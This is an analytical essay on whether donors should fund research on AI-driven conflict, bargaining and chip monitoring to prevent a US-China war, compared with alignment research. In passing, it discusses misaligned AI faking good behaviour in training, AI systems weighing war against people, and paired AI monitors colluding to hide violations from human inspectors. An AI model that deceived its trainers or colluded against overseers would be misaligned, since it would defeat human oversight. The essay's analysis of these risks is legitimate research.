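Research on conflict could also help if intent alignment fails. The Center suggests developers could still influence a misaligned system through rough changes to its training, such as leaving out situations that reward spite or a taste for risk. They would have to do this early, before the system learned to behave well in training merely to protect its real aims.

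The Center wants this mainly because it could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. By the time two misaligned systems were fighting each other, they might already have killed everyone or taken permanent control. Using the invented values from the opening example, shifting a hundredth of a percentage point of probability from astronomical threats to an empty future is worth 0.1 to someone with a strongly suffering-focused view and 0.0001 to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. It is worth nothing to a donor who counts only extinction, because peace between the systems would not reverse an extinction.

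The research still has some value if AI systems have not yet taken over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and people. Suppose a misaligned system has a 30% chance of seizing everything by fighting, and people can guarantee it 20% without a fight. A system that is indifferent to risk would fight. But if it values an outcome by the square root of its share, the guaranteed 20% is worth √0.20 ≈ 0.45 and fighting is worth only 0.30, so it takes the deal. Training that made the system more cautious could therefore save lives by preventing a war between AI and humanity, even if the system remained misaligned. But it would do little to prevent a war between the United States and China.

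A donor worried about extinction should therefore give less weight to research on where conflict-seeking preferences come from, one of the two directions the Center considers most promising. The donor should give full weight to the other, advice on bargaining that would keep aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions.

### Whether advanced AI would cooperate anyway

Even that work might be unnecessary if sufficiently advanced AI systems turn out to be extremely good at cooperating with each other, an idea Allan Dafoe has named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". This is plausible because the systems would have a lot to gain from avoiding damaging fights. They might also be able to inspect each other's code, whereas human negotiators cannot inspect each other's minds.

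The Center gives two reasons why greater capability might not be enough. First, the tools for cooperation may be too risky to use while several AI projects are still competing, because a system that is the first to open itself to inspection reveals its weaknesses to its rival. Second, basic limits on computation may keep a system from being sure that a rival will keep a promise, since it might have to predict how something as complex as itself will behave in situations that neither has met. If both systems improve, each also becomes harder for the other to predict.

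Goldstein also discusses focal points, the obvious stopping places that help enemies limit a war, such as a border or a rule against bombing cities. He doubts that people and AI systems would share enough of them, since an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. The United States and China both have cities and civilians, but they have no established limits on attacks against data centers or AI models, so a conflict that began with such attacks would have fewer obvious stopping places.

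If Dafoe's hypothesis is true, AI systems may eventually devise better ways to cooperate than anything people can develop now. The research would then matter mainly in the years before such systems exist. Those years could be the most dangerous for the United States and China, because a country that is falling behind might attack then. The hypothesis also assumes that AI systems are allowed to deal with each other, which two suspicious governments might forbid. If the hypothesis is false because of hard limits on computation, human researchers would probably run into the same limits. The research is most valuable if cooperation is too hard for AI systems to achieve in time on their own but still easy enough for people to improve.

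### Wars that leaders choose

The largest gap in the argument concerns human motives. The Center excluded problems that come purely from what people want, such as leaders who order their AI systems to wage a clearly unjustified war. That made sense for comparing conflict research with alignment research, since neither changes what leaders want. But human leaders would probably decide whether to start a war between the United States and China. If Chinese leaders ordered missile strikes on American data centers, the AI systems guiding the missiles could be perfectly aligned with them, and better bargaining between AI systems would have had no bearing on the decision.

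Leaders often choose war without wanting it for its own sake. In the preventive-war example, the declining state would happily accept a lasting share of 40%, but it attacks because it cannot rely on its rival's promise. Research could change that decision without changing anyone's motives if it gave the leaders an assurance they believed.

The Center's conditions most easily cover leaders who rely on AI advice. A president misled into war by an AI adviser would not endorse the decision on reflection. Research on how AI systems behave in crises could prevent some of these mistakes, but so could general improvements in accuracy, which developers have strong commercial reasons to make. Even with an honest and accurate AI adviser, a leader may not know whether a rival is bluffing.

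Research on bargaining would matter far more if governments let AI systems negotiate or command forces for them, but for now they are promising the opposite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that the two presidents agreed in November that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The rule is loose, since an officer who approves an AI system's plan after ten seconds is involved, and the word "major" could exclude a drone patrol or a cyberattack. Leaders might also become more willing to delegate once AI runs much of the economy and the armed forces. Still, a donor who funds bargaining theory to prevent this war is betting that governments will abandon the rule they just announced or follow it only in name.

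Verification is the most convincing reply to doubts that the research would change what states do. It can work even if people make every decision, and the monitoring of chips takes engineering that diplomacy and spying cannot replace. But verification helps only leaders who want restraint. A government that expects to win the AI race safely has little reason to let inspectors in.

The argument from extinction risk is therefore a reason to fund different work from the argument that first motivated the field. The Center's conditions are a reason to study how AI systems bargain, but for a war that human leaders would start, the main need is tools that those leaders can use and trust.

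### Whether the results would come in time

Researchers have to invent and test a method, and the two governments then have to agree on it and install it, before the crisis in which they need it. If the dangerous period has a 15% chance of beginning each year (an invented figure), the chance that it has not begun is 0.85³ ≈ 61% after three years and 0.85⁸ ≈ 27% after eight. A monitoring device that takes three years to put in place is then worth more than twice as much as an equally effective bargaining method that takes eight.

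AI will also speed up the research, but it can shorten the work on a theorem much more than the time it takes to manufacture sensors, negotiate a treaty or convince a general. A donor who pays for a proof now may get only what an AI system would have produced cheaply a year or two later. There is more reason to start early on prototypes, field trials and working relationships between American and Chinese engineers, because AI cannot easily shorten the time they take.

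These doubts are all reasons to lower *r*, the share of the danger that a research program removes. The table shows the product of four invented figures for each of two methods.

| | Monitoring of AI chips | Bargaining methods for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the danger that the method could affect | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that it is ready in time | 61% | 27% |
| Chance that both governments adopt it | 10% | 10% |
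| Reduction in that part of the danger if they do | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the total danger removed (*r*) | 0.7% | 0.14% |

Monitoring removes about five times as much of the danger here as bargaining methods do, although bargaining methods work much better where they apply. Even the larger figure is below the 1% assumed in the opening example. It also includes everything the method achieves, so it is too high if someone else would have developed the method without this research. The chance of adoption is the most uncertain entry, and the diplomacy of 2026 offers some evidence about it.

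### What the two governments have agreed

Trump's visit to Beijing in May was the first by an American president in nine years. It produced the goal of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and instructions to set up a channel for talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The Council on Foreign Relations was less hopeful, writing in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* that the new Board of Trade appeared to exclude AI, advanced chips, military technology and Taiwan. Those are the subjects most likely to matter in a war over AI.

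In September, the two countries held the first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At talks in Manhattan that month, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

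Xi and Trump accepted the idea in Washington a few days later and agreed that the dialogue would meet again by November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence.

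The two governments also disagree about where to make rules. China's foreign ministry is willing to keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

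Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. An American rule that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced a plan to map out the "strategic stability" promised in May, but gave no details or timeline. Ng expects a fourth meeting at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

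On this record, methods of testing AI systems have the clearest path to adoption. Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Tests of how models advise leaders in a crisis could become part of that exchange. The incident channel also creates a use for technical work on records that nobody can alter. A government that says its drone fired by accident would be easier to believe if it could hand over such records.

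Chip monitoring has much less existing policy to build on, because neither government has announced any limit on AI development that inspectors could check. The United States also uses export controls on chips to put pressure on China, so Chinese officials could see a device that reports what a chip is doing as another such control, or as a way to spy on them.

China's approach to its trade promises shows how the two countries make deals with little trust. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned to fulfill its side of a promise step by step instead of all at once. If two countries divide a deal into ten equal steps, one that cheats gains at most one step before the other stops. This works well for soybeans, but it would not work for a sudden breakthrough in AI, because the leading country could then ignore all the remaining steps. Successful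 trade diplomacy is therefore poor evidence that the two governments could solve the commitment problem behind a preventive war.

### How the research could do harm

Greater transparency can cause the war it is meant to prevent. Suppose the declining state in the earlier example does not know whether its rival is close to a breakthrough. Fighting is worth 0.35 to it. Waiting is worth 0.10 if the rival is close and, let us say, 0.50 if it is not. If the state thinks there is a probability *b* that the rival is close, it waits as long as

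0.10*b* + 0.50(1 − *b*) ≥ 0.35,

which means as long as *b* is no more than 37.5%. Now suppose inspectors find out the truth. If *b* was 20%, the state would have waited without the inspection, but there is now a 20% chance that it learns the rival is close and attacks. If *b* was 60%, it would have attacked anyway, so the inspection lowers the chance of war from 100% to 60%. Inspections help when fear is already high and can do harm when it is low. They are safest as part of an agreement that also stops the breakthrough.

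Information shared for safety can also help a rival plan an attack. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that AI safety talks serve American security because they offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This is ordinary advice for a country with a rival, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to share less.

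Better commitments can also make threats more dangerous. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a player who dares gets 5 if the other swerves and −9 if both dare. Suppose each government can give an AI system an irrevocable order to dare, and a rival that has not done the same sees the order and swerves. With these payoffs, giving the order is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival has already given its own is below one in six. If both governments put this chance at 10%, both would give the order and disaster would be certain. Research on avoiding incompatible commitments addresses this problem directly, but it may spread more slowly than the ability to make commitments.

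The most serious danger for a donor worried about extinction is that AI systems could cooperate with each other against people. Suppose an American and a Chinese AI system both monitor a data center, and each independently misses 10% of violations. Together they miss only 1%. If there is a 5% chance that the two systems have agreed to hide violations, the share they miss rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

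The Center acknowledged the risk of collusion in 2022 but left it out of its analysis. Dafoe's hypothesis makes this risk more worrying, since AI systems that are extremely good at cooperating would also be extremely good at colluding. Methods that let these systems read each other's code and make binding promises would help them both cooperate and collude.

Even a tiny increase in the risk of an AI catastrophe could outweigh the benefit of making war less likely. Suppose a research program lowers the chance of a great-power war by 0.1 percentage points, and such a war has a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The program then lowers existential risk by five in a million. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, an increase to 10.0005% would cancel that gain. Nobody could measure a change that small, and the research could just as easily lower the risk if better verification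 made the two countries race less. But the possibility of an increase is a reason to prefer methods that do not depend on AI systems making agreements with each other. For example, a simple power sensor that human inspectors read gives two AI systems very little opportunity to collude.

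## Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

A research program that works and does no harm can still be a poor use of money. The danger it reduces may be too small, or another program may reduce more danger for the same price.

### What the links multiply to

Only one number in the calculation comes from a published estimate, Clare's range of 0.025% to 1% for the chance of an extinction-level war this century. The other two are assumptions:

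- A third of that danger comes from wars between the United States and China that AI triggers.
- A research program removes between 0.1% and 1% of that third.

At the low end, the program cuts the risk of extinction by

0.025% × 1/3 × 0.1% ≈ 8 in 100 million,

and at the high end by

1% × 1/3 × 1% ≈ 3 in 100,000.

The high result is 400 times the low one because the extinction estimates differ by a factor of 40 and the estimates of the share of war risk removed differ by a factor of ten. But Clare at least had two methods for estimating the chance of extinction, while nobody has measured how much any research lowers the risk of war. The earlier illustrative shares, 0.7% for monitoring AI chips and 0.14% for bargaining methods, both fall within the assumed range, but the share would be zero for a program whose results no government adopted.

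A third is probably too high, because Clare's range covers all wars, including any between the United States and Russia or between China and India. If half the danger came from wars between the United States and China, and AI accounted for between a fifth and a half of those, the share would be 10% to 25%. But a war over superintelligence might escalate further than most.

### The comparison with alignment research

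Alignment research addresses a bigger risk. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover this century, in which AI systems permanently seize control from people, is 5%. The risk from AI-triggered war in the calculation above is 0.0083% to 0.33%. To do as much good per dollar, conflict research would have to remove a share of the war risk 15 to 600 times larger than the share of takeover risk that alignment research removes. For example, if $10 million of alignment research removed 0.01% of the takeover risk, $10 million of conflict research would have to remove 0.15% to 6% of the war risk.

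The gap shrinks if rivalry between the two countries also makes a takeover more likely, for example by rushing developers. If rivalry causes a tenth of the takeover risk, conflict research has another 0.5 percentage points to work on, and the factor falls to between

5% ÷ (0.33% + 0.5%) ≈ 6 and 5% ÷ (0.0083% + 0.5%) ≈ 10.

This assumes that the research removes the same share of both dangers. That is plausible for chip monitoring, which could reassure each government that the other is not racing, but much less plausible for a method that helps AI systems bargain during a crisis.

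The 5% matches the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers raised the average to 16.2%.

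In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, from 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. That leaves out a bloodless takeover and includes disasters that most people would survive, so the estimate is only a rough substitute for the risk of takeover. To do as much good as takeover research, conflict research would have to remove a larger share of the risk it addresses, and the table shows how much larger under each estimate.

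| Risk from AI this century | Counting only the war | If rivalry also causes a tenth of the AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (experts in 2026, slow progress) | 6 to 240 | 4 to 10 |
| 5% (researchers' median in 2023) | 15 to 600 | 6 to 10 |
| 10% (experts in 2026, rapid progress) | 30 to 1,200 | 7.5 to 10 |
| 16% (researchers' average in 2023) | 49 to 1,900 | 8 to 10 |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Current systems already seem to be past that, so the 10% row is the better guide, and it doubles the gap in the middle column.

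The last column barely changes because a tenth of the takeover risk is usually larger than the whole risk from the war. So the share of takeover risk that comes from rivalry matters more than the level of either risk. The factor could never exceed three if rivalry caused a third of the takeover risk, but it could be close to 100 if rivalry caused only a hundredth.

There is very little evidence about that share. Founders Pledge modeled five ways tension between great powers could lead to catastrophe, and found that most of the risk came from failed cooperation and new technologies such as advanced AI. This supports counting the indirect danger, but the model used subjective estimates for each step.

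Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models and asked for the most likely main cause. The median probability was 10%. About 88% of the answers named a loss of control over AI, and 10% named competitive pressure. The figure for competitive pressure is only weak support for the assumed tenth. Kauk thinks the answers mostly reflect published surveys and choices that developers made in training. The competitive pressure category also included competition between companies, and asking only for the main cause leaves out cases in which rivalry made developers careless and they then lost control.

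### Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related objection to Clifton's research agenda in 2020. He argued that other technical safety work would do more good unless astronomical suffering matters far more than extinction.

An AI system that is indifferent to people would have no reason to make them suffer, so Shah saw conflict and carried-out threats as the most plausible causes of large-scale suffering. Working on conflict therefore made sense for people who focus strongly on preventing suffering. For nearly everyone else, the main danger was the indifferent system itself. Shah thought this danger was more likely than catastrophic conflict and easier to reduce by technical means, and that other safety research could address it more directly.

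One reader replied that many plans for controlling AI rely on a human supervisor, who has to judge whether the system's commitments are credible. Clifton's agenda covers that question, so the work could also help against an indifferent AI. Shah agreed that the agenda was relevant but still thought other work would achieve more, and reworded the objection so that it would not imply the agenda was useless to people with other values.

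Another reader questioned whether astronomical suffering requires conflict. If a civilization spanning many galaxies used just 0.01% of its resources to run simulations that contained suffering, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Shah then limited the claim to cases in which AI systems deliberately produce suffering on a large scale. The simulation example does not help a donor worried about extinction. It also weakens the case for conflict research somewhat, because it describes a route to suffering that involves no conflict.

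The Center on Long-Term Risk later argued that aligned AI systems could still fight wars nobody endorses. This shows that alignment research would leave some danger in place, but not that the remaining danger is large enough to justify moving money away from alignment.

A better reply is that Shah compared conflict between AI systems with indifferent AI, but did not consider how rivalry between states could make indifferent AI more dangerous. If a tenth of the takeover risk comes from rivalry, research that reduces rivalry also reduces the danger that worried Shah most. That research still has to overcome a factor of up to ten.

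The estimates therefore support Shah on which danger is more likely, but it is harder to say which is easier to reduce. Alignment researchers can test a method on today's models within days, while nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a sensor prevents a war. But a method that passes these tests may still fail on much more capable systems. Shah's objection is also little help in judging the value of the next dollar, which depends on how much other people are already doing.

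### How many people already work on war

In the 80,000 Hours guide, Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on preventing great-power war or limiting its damage. The estimate has two parts:

1. The US government might employ 250,000 people on issues broadly related to great-power war. If 5% of their effort goes to the most important issues, that is equivalent to 12,500 people.
2. Another 10,000 people might work on international relations in universities and think tanks. The same 5% adds 500.

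Counting other countries could double or triple the total. The 5% is a guess, so the true number could also be much lower.

Technical research on cooperation is tiny by comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation had six employees in 2024, according to Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. It spent £1.73 million that year, including about £750,000 in grants to institutions, according to *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* from the Charity Commission for England and Wales.

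| Field or organization | People | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing great-power war (Clare's estimate) | 13,000 | No estimate |
| Existential risk from AI (an older 80,000 Hours estimate) | 400 | No estimate |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 17 | £2.36 million |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 6 | £1.73 million |

Both charities depend partly on the same donor, Macroscopic Ventures. The center's other funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and individual donors, according to its *Transparency* page (2026). Jesse Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda and led the center until January 2025, now makes grants at Macroscopic and is also a trustee of the foundation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The field's direction therefore depends on the judgment of a few people. The foundation seems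 aware of this, since its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, asked for a leader who could build "a diversified funding base".

The Center on Long-Term Risk has been shrinking. In its *2025 Budget*, it planned to spend about £1.5 million, more than a third less than it spent in 2024. Clifton's successor as head of research left in August 2025. The center sought $400,000 for 2026 to hire again, mainly for two lines of work, neither of which focuses on preventing a war between states. One studies the harmful personas that language models can adopt after training, and the other aims to get AI companies to use safe Pareto improvements.

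Funding for cooperative AI as a whole is growing fast. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*), roughly ten times what the foundation granted to institutions in 2024. The foundation also got its first chief executive in October, and the chair of its trustees wants it to "accelerate and scale its efforts" (Fernández Ashman 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

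Little of this new money is likely to go to preventing a great-power war. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* calls for research on large networks of agents that many companies and users deploy. Applicants can propose realistic test environments, studies of how networks fail, ways to monitor many agents at once, or tests of the systems that establish an agent's identity, reputation and commitments. The last of these comes closest to the commitment problem between states. The call excludes research that advocates a specific policy. A donor who wants to prevent this war would therefore have to fund particular projects instead of giving to the field in general.

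It is also too early to judge what the foundation's money has achieved. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) lists £657,000 in new grants in 2024 and a fellowship program that chose 16 doctoral students from 150 applicants. These figures are signs of interest in the field, but they are not evidence that it makes anyone safer, and the report notes that many funded projects had not finished.

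### What the size of the field implies

A small field can offer better value because the first people to work on a problem can choose the most promising projects. If each doubling of effort removes the same share of a danger, as is commonly assumed, an extra person in a field of 23 (the combined staff of the two charities) would remove about 17 times as large a share as an extra person in a field of 400. That would outweigh a factor of 6 to 10, and just outweigh a factor of 15, but would fall far short of a factor of 600.

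The figure of 400 is now too low. The UK AI Security Institute alone has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds in the past two years, according to Fernández Ashman, though not all of them work on existential risk. If 2,000 people now work on existential risk from AI (an invented figure), the advantage of the smaller field rises from 17 to 87. AI companies also have commercial reasons to fund some alignment research because customers want systems that follow instructions, but no company can expect much profit from verifying a treaty between the United States and China.

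But the result reverses if the field includes everyone who works on preventing war. An extra person among 13,000 would remove a share only about a thirtieth as large as an extra person among 400 would. Counting 13,000 people instead of 23 changes the answer by a factor of about 570, more than the 400-fold range in the funding calculation.

Neither number is right. Diplomats cannot replace the engineers who build power sensors, but their work already prevents some of the wars that a sensor might have prevented, and the sensor is useless without an agreement that diplomats negotiate. The 23 employees mostly work on other problems, and many of the people who design verification methods work elsewhere. Chip monitoring is probably much less crowded than foreign policy, but the ratio of 17 is too uncertain to be the only reason for moving money.

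Clare thinks the risk of war is at least ten times harder to reduce by a given amount than a specific risk such as a biological catastrophe. But less conflict would reduce five risks at once: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. If the five were equally large, effort spent on preventing war would achieve at most half as much as the same effort spent on one of them. Clare therefore advises people to work on preventing war only if they would be at least two or three times as effective at it as at reducing a specific risk, and calls the calculation very rough.

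If Clare's tenfold penalty also applied to technical research, conflict research would fall short of alignment research by a factor of 60 to 100, even if rivalry caused a tenth of the takeover risk. But some of Clare's reasons for the penalty apply mainly to foreign policy. Scholars disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works, so even an influential adviser may not know what to recommend, whereas an engineer can at least measure whether a sensor detects forbidden training.

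Clare also thinks the main bottleneck in preventing great-power war is putting policies into practice, not doing more research. If the same is true of verification, more prototypes will achieve little until more officials want them.

### Other ways to prevent the same war

A donor who wants to prevent war can choose between technical research and several older approaches, some of which also help prevent wars unrelated to AI.

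Diplomacy could be the best complement to technical research. Founders Pledge considers "Track II" diplomacy highly neglected. In Track II talks, people outside government, such as scientists and businesspeople, exchange information and discuss shared problems. The talks can continue when official relations break down. They cannot prove what a country's AI project is doing or bind a future government, so they do not solve the private information or commitment problem. But they could help American and Chinese engineers agree on which monitoring devices both governments might accept.

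Meetings that make both governments more likely to adopt chip monitoring might be worth more than better monitoring devices. The earlier estimate assumed a 10% chance that both would adopt it. If a series of meetings raised this to 15%, the share of the danger that monitoring removes would rise from 0.7% to 1.1%. Improving the devices enough to have the same effect could easily cost more.

Founders Pledge made a grant in October 2026 that combines diplomacy with work on nuclear risk. The grant continues a series of dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, run with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The program includes annual meetings, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

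Crisis communication, such as hotlines and agreed procedures for explaining accidents, can help regardless of what caused the crisis. But it is most useful against misunderstandings, and Clare thinks the next great-power war is more likely to start with a deliberate decision. If misunderstandings account for a fifth of the danger (an invented figure), crisis communication could affect at most that fifth before a war begins, compared with the third assumed to come from AI-triggered war. It could also help leaders stop a war that had already started. Governments already do most of this work, so a donor could probably add more by funding exercises and technical advice than by trying to build the channels.

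Nuclear security work aims to make an accidental or unauthorized launch less likely and to keep a limited war from becoming a nuclear one. The low end of Clare's range for the danger from AI-triggered war, 0.0083%, is close to the 0.01% that 80,000 Hours gives for the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons. The choice between the two fields then depends mainly on cost and on how crowded each one is.

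Founders Pledge says philanthropists have funded nuclear issues relatively well compared with new technologies, though nuclear work may still need more money. Governments spend far more. The US State Department's Global Threat Reduction program, which works against the spread of dangerous weapons, spends about $90 million a year, according to Clare. That is around 17 times what the two AI charities together spent in 2024. A donor would need to find a gap this money leaves, such as the effect of AI on nuclear warning systems.

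All of these approaches can backfire. Larger nuclear arsenals may make great-power wars less likely but worse if they happen, so it can be unclear whether a change in nuclear policy raises or lowers the risk of extinction. Founders Pledge therefore looks for projects with little potential to do harm. Joint exercises and simple monitoring devices meet that standard better than programs to change either country's nuclear strategy, or research that gives AI systems new ways to make threats.

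### If only people now alive count

Some donors give no weight to people who do not exist yet. For them, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, and a war that killed 100 million would matter too, even if humanity recovered completely.

Clare thinks a war that kills 800 million people is three times as likely as one that kills eight billion. If so, counting the smaller war adds only 30% to the expected deaths from the larger one. But this ratio comes from the same kind of power law that gives high estimates of extinction risk. If extinction is much less likely than the power law implies, most of the expected deaths come from world wars that humanity survives.

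In September 2026, the Metaculus forecast for a world war with at least 10 million deaths before 2050 was 22%. Suppose such a war would kill 100 million people on average, somewhat more than the Second World War did. The table adds these deaths to those from an extinction-level war and keeps the earlier assumptions about AI's share and the effect of research.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
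| Expected deaths from an extinction-level war | 2 million | 80 million |
| Expected deaths from a world war that humanity survives | 22 million | 22 million |
| The third that comes from AI-triggered US-China war | 8 million | 34 million |
| Lives the research program saves | 8,000 | 340,000 |

If extinction is the only outcome counted, the program would save between about 670 and 270,000 lives. Including smaller wars raises the low estimate twelvefold but the high one by only about a quarter, so the two differ by a factor of about 40 instead of 400. The case for the research then depends much less on whether a war could kill everyone.

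Cooperative AI research also compares better with alignment research. A 5% chance of a takeover that killed everyone would mean 400 million expected deaths, 12 to 50 times as many as the 8 to 34 million from AI-triggered war. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity on average, it would mean 6 to 25 times as many. A takeover that left most people alive could still ruin the long-term future, but such a takeover matters less to someone who counts only deaths among people now alive.

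If the program cost $50 million, roughly ten years of the two charities' combined 2024 spending, it would save a life for about $150 to $6,000. Estimates for the best global health charities are often around $5,000. So the research could compete with those charities and still be worse value than alignment research. But these figures depend on the assumption that the program would remove 0.1% to 1% of the danger. If it removed only 0.01%, saving a life would cost about $15,000 to $60,000.

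Timing also matters more on this view, because many people now alive will die of other causes before 2080. Preventing a war that year would therefore save fewer of them than preventing one in 2030. This favors methods that are ready soon, such as chip monitoring and crisis exercises, over bargaining theory that might take decades to influence a government.
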